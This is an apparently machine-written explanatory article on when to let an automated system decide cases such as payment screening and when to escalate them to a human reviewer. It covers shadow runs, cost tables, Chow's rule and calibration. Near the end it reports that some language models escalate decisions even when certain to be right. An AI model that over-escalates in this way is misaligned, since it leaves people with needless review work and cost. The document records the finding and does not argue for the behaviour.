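# Comparing full automation with escalation to people: shadow runs, error costs and break-even conditions

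## Two ways of deciding the same cases

Many organisations use automated systems to decide large numbers of similar cases, such as whether to let a payment through or accept a loan application. An organisation can let the system decide every case, which is full automation, or have it decide most cases and escalate the rest to a person. Escalation takes labour and time, but it may prevent some errors. To judge whether it prevents enough errors to justify the labour, the organisation can measure many of the relevant quantities by running both arrangements on the same cases while only one of them takes effect.

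Whether escalation beats full automation depends on the task and changes as systems improve. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had participants in an online experiment classify statements as true or false, then used their accuracy to work out which statements a machine should classify alone. With GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024, the best arrangement automated the statements on which the model was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. It did significantly better than full automation. The August 2026 version of the paper repeats the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. The best arrangement still sent some statements to people, though far fewer, and its estimated accuracy was only negligibly higher than full automation's. The newer estimate reuses the earlier data on people. It also covers only accuracy, and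 including the cost of people's time would weaken the case for the mixed arrangement.

### Policies, escalation and shadow runs

Suppose a company screens payments for fraud. For each payment, its system calculates p, the probability that the payment is fraudulent given the available data. A *policy* is a fixed rule that turns each case into an action (engineers often call it a configuration). "Approve if p is below 9%, otherwise block" is a policy of full automation because approving and blocking are its only actions. An *escalating policy* has a third action, *escalation*, which hands the case to a person, the *reviewer*, to decide. For example, a payment with p = 20% might go to a fraud analyst, who approves or blocks it.

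Sousa and Cardoso (2018), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, describe a simple way to build such a policy using two cutoffs on a single probability. The system decides alone below the lower cutoff and above the higher one, and a human expert looks at the cases in between.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. One is ambiguity, where good and bad cases overlap in the information the model has, or the model is too simple to separate them. The other is novelty, where a case is very different from anything in the training data. Two cutoffs on p deal with ambiguity but not novelty. A payment of a wholly new type may still get p = 0.5% and go straight through, because the rule doesn't test how familiar the payment is. One remedy in the survey is a separate filter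 that compares each case with the training data before the model makes a prediction.

Both cutoffs also assume that the system's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that they match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated system assigns p = 5% to each of 1,000 payments, about 50 of them will be fraudulent. Agarwal and colleagues write this condition as Pr(ω = 1 | θ) = θ, where θ is the system's assessment and ω equals 1 if the statement being assessed is true. A calibrated system can still be uninformative. If 2% of all payments are fraudulent, a system that assigns p = 2% to every payment is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one payment from another.

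The *expected cost* of an action is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a fraudulent payment costs the company $200 if it goes through and a legitimate one costs nothing. Approving a payment with p = 5% then has an expected cost of 0.05 × $200 = $10. Each such payment costs either $200 or nothing, but the average over many of them comes close to $10. The expected cost of a policy on a batch of cases is the sum of the expected costs of the actions it assigns.

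The *live policy* is the one whose decisions take effect, so when it approves a payment, the money moves. In a *shadow run*, a second policy receives the same cases, and its decisions go into a log but are not carried out. If full automation is live and an escalating policy runs in shadow, a payment with p = 5% goes through at once, and the log shows that the escalating policy would have sent it to a reviewer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on systems that learn by trial and error, contrasts this passive arrangement with A/B testing, in which the operator routes a fraction of the real cases through the new policy. An A/B test therefore exposes some customers to the new policy's mistakes.

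*From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes an industrial service that has to pick an outside provider for each request. Engineers had a new decision layer compute which provider it would have selected, while the old rule continued to route live traffic. In one of three representative records, the two agree. The other two records come from incidents in which the old rule kept sending requests to provider A, whose service had degraded, while the new layer recommended provider B. Three hand-picked records cannot show how often the two disagree; that requires the whole log. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that route tasks between AI workflows, recommends using shadow mode to estimate how often the new policy disagrees with the existing one and what it would cost.

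### Escalation, advice and monitoring

People also work with automated systems in ways other than escalation, and a finding about one arrangement may not hold for another. Escalation is most often confused with advice, in which the system only gives an opinion and a person decides every case. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) separates research on advice to experts from research on "learning to defer", which, like escalation, assigns each case to either the model or the expert.

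*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a survey in which clinicians read patient vignettes and were randomised to see either all of the AI's predictions or only some of them. The system withheld a prediction where showing it might have done harm, and told the clinician that it was abstaining. Withholding predictions partly offset the harm that inaccurate ones did to treatment decisions, but it also increased false negatives. Clinicians decided the difficult cases without the machine's help, much as they might under an escalation policy, but they also decided all the other cases. A similar arrangement at the payment company would save no labour, since an analyst would still have to rule on every payment.

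A policy can also combine the two by escalating a case and showing the reviewer the system's probability. Agarwal and colleagues tried escalation with and without the machine's assessment and found no statistically distinguishable difference in accuracy. The system is unsure about the escalated cases, so its assessment adds little to what the reviewer already thinks.

Caution is needed when using data from an advice study to judge an escalating policy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a rule of this kind for a task called RAVEN. The rule accepts the AI's prediction or keeps the participant's answer, depending on the gap between the model's two highest probabilities, and it had the highest accuracy of the arrangements compared. However, the participants had seen the model's probabilities when they answered, and the researchers reused those answers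 without recruiting a separate group, so they treat the result only as a reference benchmark. They also note that a model may be confidently wrong, in which case its uncertainty gives no warning, and this limitation applies to any policy based on p.

Having people review every case differs from both full automation and escalation. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people share with AI agents, has three modes. In shadow mode, the agent's output is recorded but not delivered. In trial mode, the output can reach its recipient, but a reviewer looks at every result. Production mode allows delivery under the operator's own rules, which may include confidence thresholds, so an escalating policy would normally run in this mode. An organisation that moves from trial mode to an escalating policy stops reviewing the cases it doesn't escalate, and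 so moves towards automation.

Monitoring, finally, happens after decisions have taken effect, whereas escalation happens before and can change the outcome of the case. An analyst who reads a random sample of last week's approvals is monitoring the system. She may find a pattern of fraud and have the cutoffs changed, but the money in the sampled payments has already gone. A fully automated system can still have any amount of monitoring.

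### Origins

The idea of letting a classifier decline to decide comes from machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), C. K. Chow treated the reading of worn or noisy characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. VisionBib's annotated bibliography, *General Character Recognition Issues*, lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate, along with the optimum rejection rule, now called Chow's rule. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) set out the usual modern form of the problem in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive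 Classification*. In this form, each rejection has a fixed cost, regardless of what a person then does with the case.

The US National Bureau of Standards' *Automatic Character Recognition* (1961) describes readers under development that displayed unrecognised characters to an operator, who keyed in the right ones. It also has a break-even table that includes the cost of handling rejected documents. The table assumes that each operator is paid $4,000 a year and spreads the machine's purchase price over five years. A $100,000 reader in an office of ten operators then breaks even if it rejects half of all documents, because the five remaining operators cost $20,000 a year in total and the machine costs another $20,000, which matches the original wage bill of $40,000. The table leaves out the cost of characters misread by the machine or the operators. Elsewhere the report recommends comparing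 people and machines by cost, time and error rate on the same or similar material.

The shadow run has a forerunner in parallel running, a cautious way of replacing one information system with another. Staff feed the same inputs to both systems for an agreed period, keep the old system in charge, and switch it off once the new one has met criteria fixed beforehand. The method is expensive because two systems must be run and much of the work is done twice. It suits accounts and invoices particularly well, because two invoice totals for the same order ought to match, and a mismatch means at least one system has made a traceable mistake. In a shadow run, two policies can disagree about a payment without either being faulty, and the disagreement alone is not enough to tell which was right.

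### The payment-screening example

The payment company and its figures are fictional. Policy A is full automation, and policy B escalates some cases to people. Both use the same system and the same well-calibrated p.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Payments in the batch | 10,000 |
| Cost of a false approval (a fraudulent payment goes through) | F = $200 |
| Cost of a false block (the company stops a legitimate payment) | G = $20 |
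| Review cost per escalation, whatever the reviewer decides | r = $4 |
| Reviewer miss rate (share of fraudulent payments that the reviewer approves) | β = 10% |
| Reviewer false-alarm rate (share of legitimate payments that the reviewer blocks) | α = 5% |
| Policy A | approves if p is below 1/11 (about 9.1%), otherwise blocks |
| Policy B | sends payments with p between 2.8% and 38.5% to a reviewer, otherwise does the same as A |
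| A and B both approve | 8,900 payments: 45 fraudulent, 8,855 legitimate |
| A and B both block | 100 payments: 70 fraudulent, 30 legitimate |
| A approves, B escalates | 600 payments: 25 fraudulent, 575 legitimate |
| A blocks, B escalates | 400 payments: 55 fraudulent, 345 legitimate |

A's two actions have the same expected cost at its cutoff of 1/11. Approving a payment at this cutoff costs 1/11 × $200 on average and blocking it costs 10/11 × $20, which is $18.18 either way. Approving is cheaper below the cutoff, and blocking is cheaper above it. The limits of B's escalation band are calculated in the same way, but with the review cost and the reviewer's two error rates included.

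The last four rows of the table give the true state of every payment, which a real company would not know when it had to decide. The fraud rates in these rows are consistent with the cutoffs. Of the 600 payments that A approves and B escalates, 25 are fraudulent, or 4.2%, which is between 2.8% and 9.1%. Of the 400 that A blocks and B escalates, 13.8% are fraudulent, which is also inside the band in which B escalates.

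Of the 10,000 payments in the batch, 195 are fraudulent, and 80 of those are among the 1,000 that B escalates. The two policies take identical actions on the other 9,000, letting through the same 45 frauds and stopping the same 30 legitimate customers. These errors cost the same under either policy, so the whole difference in cost between A and B comes from the 1,000 payments in the band.

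## Putting costs on automated and escalated outcomes

Policies A and B treat 1,000 payments differently. To find out which policy costs less on those payments, the company needs to know the cost of each possible outcome. That cost depends on who decided, whether the payment was fraudulent and whether the final decision was right, which gives eight outcomes.

| Who decides | Payment | Final decision | Cost |
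|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | Fraudulent | Block (right) | $0 |
| System alone | Fraudulent | Approve (wrong) | F = $200 |
| System alone | Legitimate | Approve (right) | $0 |
| System alone | Legitimate | Block (wrong) | G = $20 |
| Reviewer | Fraudulent | Block (right) | r = $4 |
| Reviewer | Fraudulent | Approve (wrong) | r + F = $204 |
| Reviewer | Legitimate | Approve (right) | r = $4 |
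| Reviewer | Legitimate | Block (wrong) | r + G = $24 |

An escalated payment costs $4 even when the reviewer gets it right, because the company pays for her time. If she gets it wrong, the company also loses as much as it would have if the system had made the mistake.

Nobody knows what the reviewer will decide when the system escalates a payment, so the policy has to use average costs. She approves 10% of frauds, so escalating a fraudulent payment costs r + βF = $4 + $20 = $24 on average. She blocks 5% of legitimate payments, so escalating one of those costs r + αG = $4 + $1 = $5 on average. These averages reduce the eight outcomes to a table of three actions.

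| Action | If fraudulent | If legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | $200 | $0 |
| Block | $0 | $20 |
| Escalate | $24 | $5 |

Some published cost models leave out reviewers' mistakes. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), which studies when language models hand decisions to people, assigns a labour cost to each escalation and a larger cost to each wrong automated decision. The omission makes sense there because the right answer is defined as whatever the person prefers. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) gives automated and escalated steps different unit costs but adds an error penalty only to the automated steps. A fraud analyst can be wrong about a payment, so a model of this kind would understate the cost of policy B. Of the 80 fraudulent and 920 legitimate payments that B escalates, the analyst lets through 8 fraudulent ones and blocks 46 legitimate ones,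 and these mistakes cost $2,520.

### Which tables make sense

The choice of action doesn't change whether a payment is fraudulent, so only the differences within a column affect which action is cheapest. Suppose the card network charges the company $15 for every attempted fraud, successful or not. The entries in the fraudulent column rise to $215, $15 and $39. Every action now costs 15p dollars more on average, so the cheapest action stays the same.

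*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a formula for the cutoff between two actions that contains only these differences. For approving and blocking, it gives $20/($20 + $200), which is A's cutoff of 1/11, with or without the fee. The fee adds $2,925 to the total under either policy, because the batch contains 195 frauds. The dollar saving from switching policies stays the same but becomes a smaller percentage of the total, so a claim that escalation cuts costs by some percentage depends on which unavoidable costs the company has included. The company can also leave out the cost of calculating p, since the system does that for every payment under both policies.

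Multiplying the whole table by a positive number doesn't change the best decisions either, because, as Elkan notes, it only changes the unit of account. With one review as the unit, r = 1, G = 5 and F = 50. This unit helps a manager who cannot put a dollar figure on annoying an honest customer but would accept five extra reviews to avoid it. Costs need not be money, and Elkan's examples include wasted time and the severity of an illness.

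Elkan considers a cost table reasonable only if a wrong decision costs more than the right one for the same kind of case. If approving cost less than blocking for both frauds and legitimate payments, the company should approve everything, whatever the value of p. More generally, an action is pointless if another costs no more in either column. Escalation avoids this problem in the example because it costs less than blocking for legitimate payments and less than approving for frauds. If a review cost $19, escalation would be pointless because it would cost $39 for a fraud and $20 for a legitimate payment, compared with $0 and $20 for blocking.

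A cost table can also be incoherent because its entries are measured from different starting points. Elkan's example is the table that came with the German credit dataset, a collection of loan applicants used to test classifiers. In that table, lending to a customer who defaults costs 5, turning away one who would have repaid costs 1, and the two correct decisions cost nothing. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The table includes the lost profit from refusing a good customer as a cost but omits the profit from lending to one.

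Elkan checks this with two groups of four applicants. The first group has one applicant for each of the four outcomes. The bank loses 5 on the borrower who defaults and gains 1 on the one who repays, for a net loss of 4. In the second group, all four applicants receive loans and repay them, for a gain of 4. The bank is therefore 8 better off with the second group, but the table gives total costs of 6 for the first group and 0 for the second, a difference of 6.

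The fault doesn't affect which loans the bank should make. A consistent table would put both refusals at 0, the default at 5 and the repaid loan at −1, leaving the differences within each column unchanged. The fault matters when the bank compares groups with different mixes of good and bad applicants, for instance when it compares one policy's costs in March with another's in April.

A baseline error within a column is worse because it can change the ranking of policies. Suppose an analyst catches a fraud that A would have approved. The company charges A $200 for the loss and also credits B with $200 for preventing it, so B appears $396 cheaper on this payment when the true difference is $196.

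### What one review costs

The simplest part of r is the analyst's pay for the minutes she spends. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI systems that escalate to a pool of experts, adds a cost of delay. Each escalation has a fixed processing cost, which may be wages or a vendor's fee. The queue also adds a cost per unit of time, from broken service agreements and lost customers, which rises at least as fast as the queue lengthens. The example's $4 includes the cost of delay at one particular workload. If escalations doubled and the company hired nobody, r would probably be higher, because each payment would wait longer.

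Escalated cases also tend to take more work than average. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, examines the reviews that companies carry out before they buy or release software, and separates the share of cases that people keep from the share of labour. If people keep 20% of cases, and those cases used to take twice the average time, they keep 40% of the original labour. If the same cases take 50% longer once the system is in place, they use 60%. These figures are illustrative, but the relationship behind them is exact:

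φ = q + Cov(T, e(T)) / h₀

Here q is the share of cases escalated, and φ is the share of the original labour those cases took. A case's original handling time is T, the average handling time is h₀, and e(T) is the probability that a case with handling time T gets escalated. When slow cases are more likely to reach a person, the covariance is positive and φ is larger than q.

Suppose the payment company's analysts once checked every payment at an average cost of $2, and payments in B's band took them twice as long as average. A manager who used the old average to budget for 1,000 escalations would set aside $2,000 for work that costs $4,000. The company could avoid this mistake by applying B's rule to old cases with recorded handling times, as Canale suggests. However, the company cannot tell from old records whether those cases will take longer once they arrive by escalation, and changing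 the cutoffs changes which cases it needs to measure.

A field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba suggests that escalated cases may take longer than cases a person handles from the start. In August 2024 the company randomly assigned customer-service workers either to supervise an AI agent on some of their chats or to handle every chat themselves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, matched the agent's chats with similar ones that a worker had handled from the start. Escalated chats lasted 9.5% longer than their matches when the worker chose to step in, 19.1% longer when an algorithm flagged a problem beyond the agent's ability, and 40.8% longer when it flagged a frustrated customer. The extra labour may have been smaller or larger than these figures, because the durations include the agent's part of the chat and workers typically had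 about three chats open at once. The increases may also not apply to fraud review, where the analyst doesn't inherit a conversation that has already gone badly.

Some human work, such as maintaining the software that routes cases to reviewers, doesn't grow with the number of escalations. Canale counts this upkeep separately and insists that each hour be allocated only once. In one invented example, 66 hours of monthly support come to 13.2 hours per case when there are five cases, and the automated process takes 45% more human work than the manual one. With 95 cases, support falls to about 0.7 hours per case, and the automated process takes 7% less human work than the manual one. If the payment company divides a fixed cost like this by its number of escalations and uses the result as r, the figure will be wrong as soon as volume changes. Subtracting the fixed cost once from the monthly savings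 from escalation is safer.

### Unnecessary escalations and other hard cases

In the example, about 615 of the 1,000 escalations turn out to be unnecessary, because the reviewer does what the system would have done anyway. The $4 review cost, r, already covers this wasted work. Charging another $4 for each unnecessary escalation would add about $2,460 to B's bill for work that the company pays for only once. In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) charge the same fixed sum for investigating every alert and contacting the cardholder, whether or not the alert was correct. They allow that a false alert may also annoy the cardholder. An extra charge is justified if it represents a real cost of this sort that r leaves out.

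Höppner and colleagues also let costs vary with the amount at stake. In their table, a missed fraud costs the full amount of the transfer, so a €1,000 transfer with a 10% chance of fraud has an expected loss of €100. A €10 investigation is therefore well worth it, even though the transfer is probably legitimate. With its flat $200, the payment company overlooks such cases. If it would lose the full amount to a fraudster, a $2,000 payment with p = 2% has an expected cost of $40 when approved, as it would be under both A and B. Sending it to a reviewer would cost about $9, including the expected cost of her errors.

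The flat figure may still be good enough for comparing the two policies as they stand. It gives the right total if the frauds that only one policy stops average $200. If B catches the larger ones, the company should add up the actual amounts instead.

People outside the company may bear part of the loss. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for consequential damage and that users are left with uncompensated losses. Suppose each fraud costs the payment company $200 and an unreimbursed customer another $300. Within the escalation band, A lets through 25 frauds and B lets through 8. Counting customers' losses therefore improves B's position relative to A by 17 × $300 = $5,100, an amount that would not appear in the company's own accounts. A regulator and a finance director could both calculate correctly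 from the same shadow log and still prefer different policies, so any comparison needs to state whose costs it includes.

The cost of an error also depends on whether someone can undo it. Suppose 80% of wrongly blocked customers complain and get their payment through at a cost of $5 each, and the other 20% leave, at a cost of $80 each. The average cost, G, is $4 + $16 = $20. Counting only the complaints would greatly understate it. Canale similarly warns that in AI reviews, a harmful error nobody detects takes no hours to repair but is still unacceptable. Xu and colleagues' risk score for AI agents multiplies the other risk factors by a measure of irreversibility, so an action that can be completely undone adds nothing to the score. This understates the risk for payments, because a reversible error does its full damage if nobody notices it in time.

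Some people want a human decision even if it is no more accurate. If the company thinks this is worth $1 to each customer whose payment a person reviews, it can subtract $1 from the cost of every escalated outcome, which is the same as setting r at $3. If customers care only about having a person behind a refusal, it can instead add $1 to the cost of each automated block. A law requiring human review of refusals would rule out automated blocking.

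There is little evidence for such a value. In the Alibaba experiment, customers rated chats that the AI agent finished alone 0.858 points lower, on a five-point scale, than similar chats handled by workers. They were about as likely to contact the company again about the same problem in both cases. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's style of communication, so a better-written agent might be rated as highly as workers, though the ratings could also reflect a preference for people.

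### Rare and ruinous losses

Two policies can have the same expected cost even if one causes steady small losses and the other carries a small chance of an enormous one. Suppose one policy loses about $10,000 a year to minor frauds, and another has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. Both have an expected cost of about $10,000 a year. If a $1 million loss would bankrupt a small firm, it has good reason to prefer the first policy.

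Xu and colleagues propose to price the failures of AI agents as an insurer would. Their premium is

P = (1 + θ) E[L] + λ CVaR₉₅(L)

where L is the loss the insurer would cover, E[L] is its expected value and θ is a proportional margin. CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, and λ sets how heavily those outcomes count. For the steady policy this average is about $10,000. For the risky one it is $200,000, because a fifth of the worst 5% of years bring a loss of $1 million and the rest bring none. With λ = 0.3 and no margin, the steady policy is priced at $13,000 and the risky one at $70,000.

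The weight on bad outcomes (λ) can decide whether controls such as human review are worthwhile. In a simulated portfolio, Xu and colleagues counted a deployment as viable if its value to the buyer covered expected claims, the charge for severe losses, and control and administrative costs. Controls could include human review, a sandbox and stopping the agent. With λ = 0, adding controls lowered the viable share from 100% to 91.6%, because they cost more than they saved. With λ = 1, they raised it from 51.5% to 67.5%. On 1,000 real records of coding agents, controls at λ = 1 raised the share only from 83.6% to 83.9%. The loss sizes come from scenarios based on public incidents, because insurers don't yet have a history of claims for such failures, and the researchers don't offer the results as final insurance rates.

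Insurance pays for a loss after it happens, while a reviewer may prevent it. Insurance also works best when losses are independent, and failures of automated systems often aren't. If a faulty model update affects every customer at once, adding customers doesn't spread the risk. The payment company has the same problem on a smaller scale, since one system scores all 10,000 payments. A new type of fraud that is scored as ordinary shopping could get through hundreds of times in a day. Expected cost is a reasonable guide for a large company facing scattered $200 losses, but it would be a poor one if the same error, repeated across many payments, could threaten the business.

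### Harms that resist a price

Some people object to putting a price on harm at all. If a screening system freezes someone's wages and she cannot pay for medicine, it seems wrong to enter her suffering as $20 and weigh it against an analyst's time. The price may reflect only what her complaint costs the company, and even a higher price implies that the company may harm her whenever it saves enough by doing so. On this view, she has a right not to be treated carelessly, and savings elsewhere don't cancel it.

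The usual reply is that every threshold implies a price, even if nobody writes it down. If the payment company refused to price fraud but told its system to escalate everything above p = 1%, it would be acting as if a missed fraud cost about $550, given its other figures. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found implied prices of this kind in language models. In one part of the study, they told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, but didn't mention costs. They estimated that Qwen3.5-9B would escalate half the time at an accuracy of 56%, and GPT-5-nano at 91%. By their formula, Qwen3.5-9B behaved as if a wrong decision cost about 2.3 times as much as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost about 11 times as much. An organisation that installed either model without checking would be accepting that model's cost ratio.

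This reply has two limits. For two other models, the estimate was above 100%, meaning that they would usually escalate even when certain to be right, which no price can explain. An implied price also shows only what a rule trades away, not whether the trade is acceptable.

Capping the share of cases left undecided is another way to avoid setting explicit error costs. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, let the user set separate caps for good and bad cases. Their method then looks for the cutoffs that best separate the two classes within those caps. This suits an organisation that knows how many cases its staff can handle but not what an error costs. The caps still involve a trade-off, since a tighter one forces the system to decide more of the doubtful cases alone. To compare their method with a rival, the researchers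 did assign costs, using 1,000 random sets for each cost model to calculate total costs.

The objection is strongest against adding every harm into a single sum. A company can accept the objection and still count the harms. For instance, it could rule out any policy that wrongly freezes more than a set number of wage payments, then choose the cheapest of the rest. The limit has to include wage payments wrongly frozen by human reviewers as well as those wrongly frozen automatically.

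## When handing a case to an accurate reviewer pays

Suppose for now that the fraud analyst is always right. Escalating a payment then costs only the $4 review, so it is worthwhile when the expected cost of the system's best decision is more than $4. This assumption gives the simplest version of the rule. It also gives an upper limit on what a review can be worth, because real analysts' mistakes make escalation less worthwhile.

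Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, gives the general rule, which is to hand over a case if the expected loss from the model's own output is at least the cost of handing it over. Taking the lower-cost option on every case minimizes the total cost because the total is the sum of the costs of individual cases. The rule works for any number of possible answers and any table of error costs. It assumes that escalating one case doesn't raise the cost of another, which may be false if both wait in the same queue.

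### Chow's rule

The rule is simplest when all errors cost the same amount, w. Let m be the probability that the system's most likely answer is right. Acting on that answer costs (1 − m)w on average and escalating costs r, so the system should act alone only if

m > 1 − r/w

Under Chow's rule, if an error costs $20 and a review costs $4, the system should act only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. Acting costs $2 on average when that chance is 90%, which is less than the review, and $6 when it is 70%, which is more.

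With only two possible answers, m is the larger of p and 1 − p. The system therefore escalates when p is between r/w and 1 − r/w, which is 20% to 80% with these costs. Since m cannot be below 50%, acting never costs more than w/2 on average, so a review that costs more than half as much as an error is never worth it. That limit applies only to two-way decisions. If a system must send a complaint to one of ten departments and its best guess has a 30% chance of being right, acting costs 0.7w on average, and a review could be worth up to 0.7w.

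The rule doesn't require exact probabilities, only which side of each cutoff p falls on. With r/w = 0.2, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, a system should give the same answer whether p is 88% or 96%, because both are above 80%. They use this fact to train classifiers that find the side without estimating p. If a system does estimate p, an error changes the decision only if it puts the case on the wrong side of a cutoff.

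Chow's 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, also shows how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases rejected at each cutoff. Suppose a company with 10,000 cases lowers the certainty it requires from 90% to 89%, and 50 fewer cases go to the reviewer. The system has a 10% to 11% chance of being wrong on each of those 50, so the change adds about five errors. If the probabilities are calibrated, adding up such steps gives the expected number of errors without checking any answers.

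### Two cutoffs for unequal costs

Early work on rejection, including Chow's, usually assumed that all errors cost the same, as Hu (2011) notes in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* In payment screening, a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a wrongly blocked customer. Approving a payment costs pF on average, blocking it costs (1 − p)G, and escalating it costs r. A review is cheaper than approving when p is above r/F, and cheaper than blocking when p is below 1 − r/G. The system should therefore escalate when

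r/F < p < 1 − r/G

In the example, the lower cutoff is 4/200 = 2% and the upper one is 1 − 4/20 = 80%.

| p | Approve | Block | Escalate | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.00 | $19.80 | $4 | Approve |
| 2% | $4.00 | $19.60 | $4 | Approve or escalate |
| 5% | $10.00 | $19.00 | $4 | Escalate |
| 9.1% (1/11) | $18.18 | $18.18 | $4 | Escalate |
| 50% | $100.00 | $10.00 | $4 | Escalate |
| 80% | $160.00 | $4.00 | $4 | Block or escalate |
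| 90% | $180.00 | $2.00 | $4 | Block |

A missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a review, so a 2% chance of fraud is enough to justify one. A false block costs five times as much as a review, so the company should review a payment it would otherwise block only if there is at least a 20% chance that it is legitimate. Review is therefore worthwhile when the chance of fraud is between 2% and 80%. Policy B's range is narrower, at 2.8% to 38.5%, because its reviewer makes mistakes.

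A review saves most at p = 1/11, where approving and blocking both cost $18.18. At any other value of p, one of them costs less. If a review costs $18.18 or more, it doesn't save money on any payment, and the escalation band is empty. In general, the two cutoffs meet when r reaches FG/(F + G). Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, derived this limit for cases where a human expert's investigation costs the same whatever the true answer is. Beyond it, the best classifier is an ordinary one that never abstains. He calls the limit the harmonic mean of the two error costs, but it is half of that mean. If both error costs equal w, the limit is w/2, the same as under Chow's rule.

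A review can therefore waste money even when it costs less than either kind of error. The company doesn't know whether a payment is fraudulent, but for every value of p, either approving or blocking costs $18.18 or less on average. An accurate review at $19 would cost more than that, even though it would cost less than blocking a legitimate customer and far less than letting a fraud through.

Raising the cost of fraud barely changes this limit. If each missed fraud cost $2,000, the limit would rise only to $19.80, because the company can always block a payment for $20 or less. But the lower cutoff would fall from 2% to 0.2%, so many more payments might need a review.

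The $18.18 limit applies to the most doubtful payment, and the average saving per payment over a batch is smaller. On the 1,000 payments that B escalates, A lets through 25 frauds at $200 each and blocks 345 legitimate payments at $20 each, for a total of $11,900. If an accurate reviewer handled those payments, B would cost less than A if each review cost less than $11.90. At a review cost between $11.90 and $18.18, escalation could still save money, but only with a narrower band. At $15, the band would be 7.5% to 25%.

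Analysts may not have time to review every payment in the band. Pietraszek caps the share of cases a classifier may leave undecided at the rate at which the expert can work divided by the rate at which cases arrive. Under a cap, a review that reduces expected error costs by more than its own $4 cost is not necessarily justified, because it takes time that could go to another payment. After the cost of review, escalating a payment with p = 3% saves $2, while escalating one with p = 9% saves $14. The company should escalate the payments with the largest savings, which is equivalent to raising r in the formula until the band holds only as many payments as the analysts can handle. Raising r to $10, for example, narrows the band to 5% to 50%.

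### When the probabilities are wrong

All these cutoffs assume that p is calibrated. Guan and colleagues go further and say that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which they say is impossible in practice. How much an error in p matters depends on its size and on how many cases lie near a cutoff.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju work out the effect of a constant bias in a system's confidence when all errors cost the same. If a system overestimates its true chance of being right, m, by μ, it acts whenever m + μ is above the cutoff, which lowers the real cutoff on m by μ. With a $20 error and a $4 review, a system that is overconfident by 10 percentage points acts alone once its true accuracy reaches 70%, instead of 80%. At 70%, acting has an expected cost of $6, $2 more than a review. A system that is underconfident by 10 points escalates cases on which it is up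 to 90% accurate. At 90%, a $4 review avoids an expected loss of only $2.

They prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. The proof implicitly assumes that some cases fall between the right cutoff and the shifted one, since otherwise the bias has no effect. If cases are evenly spread around the cutoff, doubling the bias doubles both the number of misrouted cases and the average loss on each, so the total loss quadruples. A one-point bias costs at most $0.20 on any case here, so a small bias may not be worth much effort to remove.

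For the payment company, a bias in p costs more at the lower cutoff. If the system understates every p by one point, it approves payments whose true probability of fraud is between 2% and 3%, which costs up to $6 each, or $2 more than a review. At the upper cutoff, the same bias sends payments with a true p between 80% and 81% to the analyst when blocking them would be cheaper, but the extra cost is at most $0.20 each. The batch also has far more payments with a low p than with a high one. A company with limited time to check calibration should therefore start with the payments that score around 2%.

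The company can easily correct a bias it has measured. If payments scored at 1% turn out to be fraudulent 2% of the time, the company can put the lower cutoff at a score of 1%. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They propose a separate threshold for each class, and report that this gave better results on remote-sensing images.

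Pietraszek's method needs only a score that ranks cases by how likely they are to be bad, not a probability for each case. It sets both cutoffs by counting errors on past cases whose true answers are known. Guan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which methods of this type beat Chow's rule on real data, although the two are equivalent in theory. The payment company could use such a method only if it had reliable answers for enough past payments, including ones it blocked.

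### How language models choose between acting and escalating

When a language model can choose whether to act or ask a person, it applies its own cutoff. To estimate these cutoffs, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on four main tasks built from records of human decisions, which they treated as correct. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

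For each case, the model received a description and usually a hint about how predictable the case was, such as the fact that lenders had approved 91% of applications from people with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, and in the next message chose whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers then fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy. They took the accuracy at which this line crossed 50% as the model's implicit threshold, so a higher threshold means more escalation.

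| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
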